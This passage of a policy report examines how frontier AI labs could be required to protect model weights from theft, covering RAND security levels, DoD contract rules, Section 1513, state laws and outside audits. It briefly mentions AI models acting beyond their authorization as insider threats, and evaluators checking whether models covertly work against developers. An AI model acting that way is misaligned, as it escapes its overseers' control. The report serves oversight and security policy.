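Limits on output are also hard to combine with selling access to a model. For SL4, RAND suggests that the data leaving a protected group of machines each year should not exceed about 5 percent of the size of the weights. For one terabyte of weights, this is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes a second. At four bytes per token (a word or part of a word), the machines could produce about 400 tokens a second, enough for only eight customers at a time if each received 50 tokens a second. A lab could run many such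 groups, but a thief could then take a different part of the weights from each. RAND says the right limit needs more research, and its experts disagreed about whether such limits are practical.

The SL5 draft avoids this problem by allowing no public access. It covers models that a lab trains and uses internally, especially to automate its own AI research. A lab that also sold such a model to customers would have to run the customer version outside the SL5 network, where a thief could target it. RAND's version of SL5 would allow public use through tamper-resistant devices that never release the weights, but nobody had built such a device for AI models when RAND proposed the idea.

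These controls also conflict with researchers' need for access to the weights. At SL3, RAND would let 100 people run their own code on the weights with limits on output, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Some of the experts thought that securing the weights would require limiting access to a few dozen people at most, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Popular software for debugging models and studying how they work requires full access to the weights, so researchers would have to change their tools as well as their habits. The SL5 draft goes further and bans interactive programming inside the weight enclaves. Researchers would have to get their code tested and digitally signed before running it there.

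Contractors also limit access to people who need it for their work. An engineer on a radar contract usually knows which drawings the work requires, but AI researchers often learn what they need from the model by experimenting with it.

Limits on data output would do little to protect a lab's research methods, because these are much more compact than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge and proposes a separate set of five security levels for it. Clearances and reporting duties deal with people, so they are probably more useful for protecting research methods than for protecting weights.

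Incidents at AI companies in 2026 also showed that a model itself can act beyond its authorization, a risk that neither SP 800-171 nor the classified rules account for. The SL5 draft treats such a model as a kind of insider threat but leaves specific measures against it to a later version.

### Breaches and leaks

State hackers have repeatedly broken into the networks of American defense contractors. In February 2022, the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that Russian state hackers had been targeting cleared contractors since at least January 2020. The hackers had stolen sensitive unclassified information and export-controlled technology, and kept access to some networks for at least six months.

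In October 2022, the same agencies described a break-in at another, unnamed defense company. Several skilled groups had probably been inside its network, some of them for a long time. The first got in around January 2021, and CISA did not begin responding until that November.

These companies were subject to the CUI rules or similar ones, but the advisories don't describe how well they complied. The requirement did not prevent the break-ins, but without that information these cases don't show whether companies that met it were safer. They also provide little evidence about classified networks, because the February advisory concerned unclassified information.

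The worst known failures of the classified system have come from people with clearances. Edward Snowden, who worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, gave journalists a large collection of NSA documents in 2013. Another Booz Allen employee, Harold Martin, took classified material home for about two decades before his arrest in 2016. Prosecutors estimated that investigators had seized about 50 terabytes of data from him, though they had not yet established how much was classified. By comparison, RAND estimated that the largest models of 2024 were in the range of terabytes.

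Government employees have done similar damage. RAND cites Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade, and Robert Hanssen, whom it describes as the most damaging spy in the FBI's history. Vetting stopped none of these four people, and all had access to secrets through their jobs. Their cases support RAND's view that a lab should limit what even trusted employees can copy.

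AI companies have also had weights leak. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

### Whether compliance reduces intrusions

These failures don't prove that the controls are useless, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. The news eventually covers successful spies, but usually not those who gave up on a well-protected company. The companies with the strictest controls also tend to have the information that foreign states want most, so they may face more attacks than companies with weak security.

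Compliant companies can report more breaches than non-compliant ones despite suffering fewer, because they detect a larger share of them. In a hypothetical example, hackers break into 20 of 100 compliant companies and 40 of 100 non-compliant ones. The compliant companies keep better logs and discover 15 of their 20 intrusions, while the others discover only 10 of their 40. The compliant group would report 50 percent more break-ins even though it had half as many.

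No published study appears to compare intrusions at contractors that met SP 800-171 with those at similar contractors that did not. The closest evidence is for Cyber Essentials, the British government's basic security certification. The government says that organizations with those controls make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. That is encouraging, but organizations that choose to get certified may also be more careful in other ways. Cyber Essentials is also aimed at common attacks, so its success would not show that a longer list of controls can stop a foreign intelligence service.

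DoD could get better evidence from records it already has by comparing companies' DIBCAC assessments with the incidents they later reported, adjusting for company size and the sensitivity of their work. It would also need to search a sample of networks for undiscovered break-ins, because some companies would not notice intruders.

### What labs say about their own security

Labs have used security levels mainly to describe their goals. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommended SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. These recommendations were for future models and did not show what level the company had reached.

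When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights. Its policy at the time did not require these controls to stop state programs that specifically targeted the company. That puts the goal no higher than SL3 on RAND's scale, though this comparison is an inference because Anthropic's standard is not part of that scale.

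An outside assessment from the same year was less favorable. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on how governments could control advanced AI, no company met SL3 in July 2025. Outsiders can do little to check this claim or Anthropic's, and both may be out of date.

The SL5 draft offers more recent but indirect evidence. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, including OpenAI's chief information security officer, contributed to it, although being listed as contributors does not mean they endorse every requirement. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. When the draft appeared in March 2026, no lab could have met its requirements, because the accelerators on the market did not yet have the necessary security features.

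## What legal authority could reach AI developers

Facility clearance and CMMC requirements bind a company only through its contracts and the government information it holds, so even a lab that sells to DoD can leave most of its models outside both systems.

### What a defense contract covers

Suppose Larkspur AI, an invented lab, sells access to its Model A to the public and to DoD. It has also trained a version of Model A on the Navy's maintenance records, which are CUI. Its researchers use Model B, a more capable model that it hasn't released.

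Larkspur must meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 on the systems that hold the Navy's records. The special version probably needs the same protection, because a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data. The rules don't cover the ordinary weights of Model A or any of Model B, because Larkspur made them with its own money and without government information. If Larkspur installs a copy of Model A on a classified network, the rules for that network protect the copy but not the original, which stays on Larkspur's commercial network and could be stolen from there.

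Several labs sell to DoD, which in 2025 awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It is harder to find out which labs hold facility clearances, because cleared companies may not advertise the fact. Having a model on a classified network doesn't show that a lab is cleared, since the lab can supply it through companies that already are. In 2024, Anthropic offered its Claude models on a Secret-level network through Palantir and Amazon's cloud business.

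DoD wants more commercial AI on these networks. On October 27, 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, ordered a study of the obstacles, MeriTalk reports. A DoD advisory board will examine the physical facilities that vendors need, how they get access to the networks, and whether one security authorization could serve several military departments. The study must start by November 26 and finish within 12 months.

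A common authorization would make passing one security check worth more to a lab, which might then accept stricter terms. But the study is about getting products onto DoD's networks, which is a separate problem from how a lab protects the original weights on its own systems.

### Section 1513

Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, enacted in December 2025, gives DoD a way to set security requirements for those weights. It directs DoD to write a security framework for AI and then require its contractors to follow it.

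The definitions in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) are much broader than the definition of CUI. They cover any AI system that DoD acquires and "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying it. The statute lists source code, model weights, details of methods and algorithms, training data, and the software used to evaluate the system. The definitions apply regardless of who paid for the training or where the information came from.

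The rules would bind any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such technology under an agreement with DoD. This includes a cloud company that only runs a lab's model on its machines.

| At Larkspur | Do the CUI rules apply? | Would section 1513 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The Navy's records | Yes | Yes, as data used to develop the special version |
| The version of Model A trained on them | Probably | Yes |
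| The ordinary weights of Model A | No | Probably, if DoD acquires the model |
| The code and methods behind Model A | No | On the same condition |
| Model B | No | Not unless DoD acquires it, or a system that it helped to develop |

The answers about section 1513 are inferences from its wording, and two are open to argument. The statute doesn't specify whether DoD "acquires" a model when it only buys access over the internet. Larkspur could argue that DoD bought a service and never received the weights. The answer in the last row is even less certain. If Larkspur uses Model B to write the training code for a model that DoD later buys, Model B is arguably a component involved in that model's development. DoD could read the law this way, but it must also, as far as practicable, keep the requirements "narrowly tailored" to the technology each company handles.

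The framework must cover supply chains, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring, incident reporting and insider threats. For insider threats, the statute mentions only DoD's own workforce, but its list is not exhaustive, so DoD could also cover the labs' employees. It would need to, because a lab's researchers have far more access to the model weights than DoD's staff do.

Security must be proportional to the risk that theft or tampering with the technology would pose to national security or foreign policy. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of "national security systems", the government's term for systems used in intelligence, command of forces, weapons and classified work. This standard is much higher than the 110 requirements.

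DoD must also weigh these benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment. Congress gave no formula, so DoD could reach very different answers. Recent policy favors speed. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". In June, President Trump ordered DoD, which would also write the security rules, to update its purchasing procedures within 120 days so that it could bring in the most advanced models quickly. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, think Congress may have to press DoD to weigh the benefits and drawbacks rigorously.

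Under Section 1513, DoD must put the requirements into its purchasing rules or "take other similar action", and must build on existing frameworks, including CMMC, as far as feasible. The section does not name an inspector or set a penalty. But a lab that accepted the requirements as contract terms and knowingly billed DoD while breaking them would risk a False Claims Act case, as Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* warns.

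DoD would have to word the clause carefully for it to reach labs. Under DoD's rewritten purchasing rules, a clause applies to commercial products and services only if it mentions them, according to *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*. A lab that sells DoD the same subscription it sells to everyone else could claim that exemption, or CMMC's similar one for off-the-shelf products, unless DoD removed both exemptions.

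### Deadlines and progress

Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It required only a status update to its defense committees within 180 days, by June 16, 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains. In July, the Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets* noted that the date had passed. DoD does not appear to have published a framework since then.

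Parts of the act that depend on changes to the purchasing rules can take two to four years or longer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*. Counting from enactment, the AI requirements would appear in contracts between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029, or later. CMMC took nearly six years from the law that prompted it.

DoD can work faster when it chooses to. The White House budget office told agencies in December 2025 to apply the administration's "unbiased AI" principles to their contracts, and DoD issued its contract language in fall 2026. Vendors have 15 business days to answer a notice about a suspect output, and DoD may ask them about training, evaluations and safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. These terms concern political neutrality, but DoD could use similar terms to ask about weight security.

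DoD suspended mandatory outside certification seven months after Congress told it to build on CMMC. If DoD attached the AI requirements to CMMC as it now stands, a lab would assess its own compliance. Section 1513 doesn't require self-assessment, since DoD could send its own assessors or write a separate rule, but DoD can no longer rely on the ready-made system of checks that Congress had in mind.

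The neighboring section 1512, which covers DoD's own use of AI, required a department-wide security policy by mid-June 2026 and a report to Congress by August 31. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires the policy to address tampering, supply chain attacks and "model extraction", in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. The report must identify gaps in DoD's security and any new legal powers it needs. DoD could have used the report to ask for authority over labs, but it went to the armed services committees and does not appear to be public.

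Proposals for fiscal year 2027 deal more with reporting than with inspection. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed a DoD program to report, track, analyze and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A separate Senate bill would cover incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to DoD. Reports of attempted thefts would be useful, especially if DoD combined them as DCSA does with reports of suspicious contacts, but they would not reveal a theft that the lab had missed.

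### Turning down the work

Section 1513 binds a lab only if the lab wants DoD's business. If Larkspur earned a profit of $50 million a year from DoD, and the new requirements cost it $80 million a year in extra security and slower research, it would do better to give up the contract. Or it could keep selling DoD an older model while its best one stayed outside the rules. A broad reading of "associated components" would protect more of Larkspur's work if it kept the contract, but would also give it more reason to give the contract up.

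Anthropic's dispute with DoD shows what can happen when a lab refuses the department's terms. The company had a $200 million contract and was the first frontier lab to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. DoD wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

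DoD responded in early March 2026 by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws, the first time it had publicly done this to an American company. DoD's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from the department's systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in DoD work. President Trump had also told all federal agencies to stop using them, and Hegseth had banned defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

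The courts split. In August, the California court set aside the designation under the first law, which applies only to threats from an "adversary". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found Anthropic had enforced its contract terms in good faith, and that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking about AI policy.

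In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and the majority held that building restrictions into Claude through training counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. The dissenting judge warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked. The ruling leaves the DoD ban in place but does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government, according to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

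On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the government opposed the request on November 18. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably agree to hear the case.

The financial evidence suggests that a leading lab can afford to refuse. Anthropic's executives said the designation could cost the company billions of dollars in business, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the "vast majority" of its customers would be unaffected, and told employees that the public saw the company as heroes. An April court order excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) cites this as some evidence that Anthropic gained from its refusal. On November 19, the company raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing,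 according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is about 400 times the value of the DoD contract.

Investors may have valued the company for reasons unrelated to DoD, and it might have raised more without the ban. The dispute was also about how DoD could use the models. A lab has its own reasons to prevent theft, so it might accept demanding security terms much more readily than it would give up limits on surveillance and weapons. The case therefore shows that one lab could survive losing DoD's business, but not that labs would give up that business to avoid an inspection.

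The designation showed that DoD can put pressure on a lab through the lab's other customers. A contractor that uses Claude in its accounting software may drop Claude altogether because it can't tell whether the software counts as part of its DoD work. DoD could conceivably use the same threat against a lab whose security is poor. However, the law fits the risk of someone tampering with a model DoD uses better than the risk of someone copying the weights without altering the model. The law also gives DoD no right to inspect the lab, and DoD would lose the model if it carried out the threat.

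Labs may also now be warier of letting DoD examine their security, because a lab has less reason to show officials its weaknesses if they might use a security power in an unrelated dispute. Even supporters of DoD's position accept that taking the work is voluntary. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticized the California decision but wrote that a company may "decline its business" with the government.

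A lab would find it harder to refuse terms set jointly across the government, because more of its revenue would be at stake. In February 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for many civilian agencies, proposed a clause on safeguarding AI systems that would add security and disclosure duties to all contracts that supply AI. Password Protected's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026) calls it one of the most comprehensive efforts of its kind. But the clause would not bind a lab that sells only to private customers.

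### Powers that don't depend on a contract

The table compares other bases for protecting weights that a lab trains for commercial sale.

| Basis | Does it cover security? | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Yes, but it rarely applies to private work | DCSA or another federal agency | Loss of access, prosecution |
| Export control | It limits transfers, and could attach security conditions to a license | The Commerce Department | Fines, and prison for willful violations |
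| A federal license | It could, if Congress created one | An agency chosen by Congress | Loss of the right to train or sell models |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, in a framework the lab writes itself | No routine inspector | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties from January 2027 | A state oversight office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
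| The White House accord | Only if a lab counts it among its internal controls | An external auditor | None in law |

Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it, so they cannot simply classify a lab's weights as Secret. The Atomic Energy Act is an exception because it covers nuclear weapons information regardless of who created it. In 2001 the Department of Energy used the act to classify a privately developed method of enriching uranium with lasers. Congress could pass a similar law for model weights, but then only cleared people could handle them, and a lab would struggle to run the model on ordinary commercial servers.

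Export control already applies to privately developed technology. In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended it to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but four months later the department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Such a rule penalizes a lab for sending its weights to a restricted country but doesn't provide for inspections of whether a foreign intelligence service could steal them. Export law can also treat sharing technology with a foreign employee inside the United States as an export, though it exempts permanent residents, who cannot get a security clearance.

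The federal government has also required labs to report on the security of their model weights without buying anything from them. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Developers of the largest models had to report who possessed the weights and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Labs would have been describing their own security, but officials could at least have chosen the questions.

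A license would reach every lab and could carry the strongest sanction. Nuclear power plants already need a federal license whether or not they sell electricity to the government, and federal inspectors test their guards with mock attacks. The current administration opposes licensing AI development. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, explicitly rejects the view that security requires it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

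Even with a statute, inspectors would not automatically have DCSA's freedom to look anywhere. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in. Courts make exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, and Congress might have to show that frontier AI belongs among them. Contractors consent to inspections in advance, which is one reason a contract can allow deeper inspections than a general law.

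### State laws and the White House accord

Two state laws directly cover the commercial model weights that contractor rules miss. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against theft and tampering, including by insiders. However, the company decides how strict its framework is, and no inspector checks the company's network against it. The attorney general could sue a company for violating its framework, but would first have to learn of the violation, perhaps from an employee. New York's RAISE Act is similar and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

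Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires audits starting in 2028. How useful these audits are for securing model weights will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who only compares a lab's records with its published framework could approve weak security that the lab had described accurately. Testing access controls and trying to copy the weights would provide much better evidence. California also passed laws in 2026 on AI auditors. Standards for auditors can make audits more trustworthy, but they help outsiders only when a lab has to hire an auditor and provide access to the relevant systems.

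State AI laws could also be overridden. Congress dropped an attempt to do this shortly before it passed the last defense authorization act, and Basumallik and colleagues think the next act could include another.

Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on September 29, 2026, without waiting for legislation. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court, so a company that fired its auditor would risk only embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

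A company that lies about keeping a voluntary promise can still face legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers about their security. Labs with publicly traded shares, now including Anthropic, must also generally disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material. The theft of a lab's best model's weights would probably be material. These laws punish false statements and late disclosure, so a lab with poor security could comply by saying very little until a material incident occurred.

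## What a comparable regime for AI labs would require

No American law now in force provides for on-site inspections of how well a frontier lab protects its model weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest plan for outside checks. The lead author works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, and several co-authors work for groups that already evaluate labs' models, so they have an interest in the idea. They are still frank about what audits can miss.

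The plan covers information security, including model theft, along with misuse, unintended model behavior and wider social harms. It grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), which describes how sure the assessors can be of their findings. This differs from RAND's security levels, which describe how strong a lab's defenses are. An audit could therefore have a high AAL even if it found that the lab's security was very poor.

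| Level | Length | What assessors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | One system and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Several systems, internal records and staff from several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
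| AAL-3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself, and compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and short-notice inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 achievable now and recommend AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't think the two higher levels are feasible yet, partly because assessors would need to know that the company hadn't hidden anything important.

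In a C3PAO's assessment, as in AAL-2, the assessors test controls directly, but the assessment covers only the network inside the company's chosen boundary. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to look at the whole company, because a lab can guard its public service well while leaving its training machines exposed.

### Which companies to cover

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act spare smaller labs from provisions that apply only above $500 million in annual revenue, according to the legal site Lawfare. Startups dispute that such thresholds protect them from compliance costs.

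Revenue is also a poor guide to what a thief could steal. A company focused on research may have a very capable model before it has many customers. Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems by capability, as those no more than a year behind the best. They suggest stricter audits for companies that, in the past year, have produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time.

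A capability threshold fits the risk better, but someone has to measure each model's capability. A lab's most capable model may be one outsiders haven't seen, so the lab would have to report it. The rule would also have to cover any cloud company that stores the weights. The protection can end once a lab publishes a model's weights, because nobody needs to steal them after that.

### Which standard to use

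AI labs have no agreed equivalent of the list of 110 security requirements that DoD contractors had years before CMMC. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts, found no security standard written specifically for AI data centers and proposed developing one in phases, starting with current best practice. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats these sites as a distinct class of infrastructure because they hold so much value in one place.

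Several groups are working on security standards for AI labs. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at NIST lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 Task Force's draft, and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The SL5 draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, has 43 controls in ten families and is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security controls.

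NIST also published its own draft that month, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes it as an analysis of threats and gaps, with basic recommendations. The draft could help in writing a standard, but assessors would need something more exact to pass or fail a lab.

By June 2027, DoD must also finish a framework for assessing AI models. Basumallik and colleagues explain that it will cover the models DoD uses, so it probably won't examine how labs protect their own copies.

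SL3 seems the more realistic starting point because labs can't yet buy chips that meet the SL5 draft. A regulator could set a date for SL4 and meanwhile begin work on the parts that take a long time, such as buildings and hardware.

The standard would also need to distinguish the few measures that do most to stop theft from the many that support them. Redspin has proposed this for CMMC, with technical tests for a small set of controls and self-assessment for the rest. At a lab, the tested set might include limits on copying weights, isolation of the machines that hold them, and protection of the logs. Assessors would try to defeat these measures, not only confirm that they exist.

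If labs know exactly what the assessors will try, they may prepare for the test and neglect everything else. Brundage and colleagues recommend keeping the goals stable and letting the methods change. For example, a rule could require that nobody with a researcher's account be able to remove a usable copy of the model unnoticed, and let assessors decide how to test this.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match him. The White House accord later that month included a looser promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes that promise as covering safety practices.

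Anthropic has begun giving this access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture and will pay for its work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

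OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their assignments:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.
- METR will assess alignment (whether models behave as intended) and monitoring.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests.

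The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that they fall short of Altman's promise. The terms of Apollo's agreement support his argument. Apollo's researchers can examine only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, and can speak only with employees OpenAI selects, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, though it agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavorable.

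OpenAI's four assignments cover how models behave, and none tests whether a spy could copy the weights. Anthropic's commitment to outside assessment of its "models and safety practices" could include weight security, but it doesn't promise such a test. A lab could keep all these pledges and still have weak protection against theft.

The arrangements could still make security audits easier to start. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure on-site environment, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes, all of which security assessors would need. But they would need different skills, since someone good at finding deceptive behavior in a model may know little about breaking into a data center.

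Evaluators with employee-like access are also insiders whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit, so a lab would have to vet them as carefully as it vets its own staff.

### How often to assess

CMMC certificates last three years, which is a long time for an AI company that may replace its best model several times in that period. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing a company's general security once or twice a year, with extra reviews after events such as a major training run, a release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover anything that changes faster. They also suggest automatically downgrading a certificate if the conditions behind it change.

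Someone would have to define which changes at a lab require a new review. Redspin complains that CMMC's guidance on recertification is ambiguous enough to raise costs, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no agreed threshold either. A workable rule might require a new review when a lab moves model weights to another site or greatly increases the number of people who can copy them.

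Redspin also suggests checking some settings automatically, directly on the company's systems. Assessors could then quickly learn that a lab had turned off a control. But a live connection to an assessor could give attackers another way in, so the data should flow only outward and never include the weights.

### Who pays

An assessor that a lab chose and paid would have the same conflict of interest as a C3PAO. Brundage and colleagues note that auditing rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. They doubt that an AI auditor could easily stay below those limits.

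In a regime covering eight labs, a firm that assessed all of them for equal fees and did no other work would get 12.5 percent of its revenue from each. If two such firms split the labs evenly, each lab would supply 25 percent of its assessor's revenue. More competition between assessors would therefore make them more dependent on individual labs, unless they had plenty of other work.

A levy on the labs could fund the assessments instead, and a public body could choose the assessor. The labs would still pay, but they couldn't reward an assessor for a favorable result. Brundage and colleagues say that at AAL-3, payment must come from a source other than the company under audit.

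Non-profits in talks with Anthropic would use their own funding, so the lab would not pay them, but their work would depend on donors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model" (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*).

### Who sees the results and what failure costs

A detailed report on a lab's security would be very useful to an attacker. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board, its relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, and the assessor would confirm that the summary is fair.

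The summary should also list what the assessors were not allowed to examine. Otherwise a lab could keep its weakest data center out of the assessment and publish an accurate but misleading pass. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. A security assessor could ask for the same right and use it without revealing how to attack the company.

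The penalty for failure is harder to design. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei wants mandatory outside testing and a government agency that can block or withdraw dangerous models. But blocking a release does little to protect poorly secured weights, because a thief can steal an unreleased model.

More suitable penalties would restrict where the lab stores the weights and who can access them, or delay the training of a more capable model until the lab fixes the problem. Labs could have a deadline for fixing minor failures, like the 180 days CMMC allows. If a lab refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that assessors assume the worst about what they couldn't see.

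### How many assessors labs would need

Suppose ten assessors spend twelve weeks a year reviewing each of eight labs. The reviews would take 8 × 10 × 12 = 960 person-weeks, which is the work of about 22 full-time staff if each works 44 weeks a year. All of these inputs are assumptions.

In practice the number would be slightly higher. A fixed team of ten could complete three twelve-week reviews in 44 weeks, so eight labs would need three teams, or 30 people. That is less than a tenth of DCSA's 329 field staff in 2025. If each person cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $15 million, or just under $1.9 million per lab, which is consistent with the rough AAL-2 estimate.

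| Assumed arrangement | Staff | Cost a year at $500,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 960 person-weeks, perfectly scheduled | 22 | $11 million |
| Three fixed teams of ten | 30 | $15 million |
| Ten people at each lab all year | 80 | $40 million |

Apollo's pilot with OpenAI involves six people for four months, or about 104 person-weeks. That is nearly as many as the 120 assumed for each lab here, and Apollo's team is studying only one kind of risk, so a review of an entire lab's security could easily take longer than twelve weeks. But even 80 assessors would be far fewer than CMMC needed for tens of thousands of companies.

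The difficulty is finding people who understand how a leading state attacks a network. If three of the ten reviewers needed that experience, the program would need only about seven such people full time. Most people with that experience probably work for intelligence agencies, security companies or the labs, which would want to keep them. If two of the seven left for a lab, the program would lose more than a quarter of its capacity for this work.

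Requiring assessors to be independent would shrink the pool further. Many frontier AI experts hold shares in the companies they would be assessing, according to Brundage and colleagues, who would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly. Background checks also add delay, and Redspin says that CMMC assessors without an earlier clearance should expect to wait twelve months or more. A program with seven specialists could not manage with a few of them still awaiting approval, as CMMC could.

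Assessors also need enough access to use their skills. An expert who can interview only staff chosen by the lab, or test only a copy of the network, may find less than an average assessor with unrestricted access.

### Foreign researchers

A rule that only US citizens could work with protected weights would exclude many researchers. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a Center for Security and Emerging Technology finding that, as of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad. That share overstates how many would be excluded, since it includes naturalized citizens and Americans with foreign degrees. Labs don't publish figures for their own staff.

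Anthropic has already been briefly subject to such a rule. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required it to get an export license before giving any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and shut out its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30. The episode shows how disruptive a sudden nationality rule can be, although this one covered use of the models as well as access to their weights.

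ClearanceJobs, which serves workers with clearances, argues that a secure AI program needs cleared staff to develop, test and monitor its systems. One compromise is to require clearances only for staff who work in an enclave that holds the model weights.

Suppose Larkspur AI, the invented lab, employs 1,000 researchers, including 350 foreign nationals. A citizenship rule for all research would exclude all 350. If the rule covered only people who work directly with the weights, and there were 50 of them with the same proportion of foreign nationals, about 18 people would have to move to other work. The other 332 could keep using the models through software that doesn't let them copy the weights.

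Those 18 might be the people who understand the model best, and staff outside the enclave would still know the lab's research methods.

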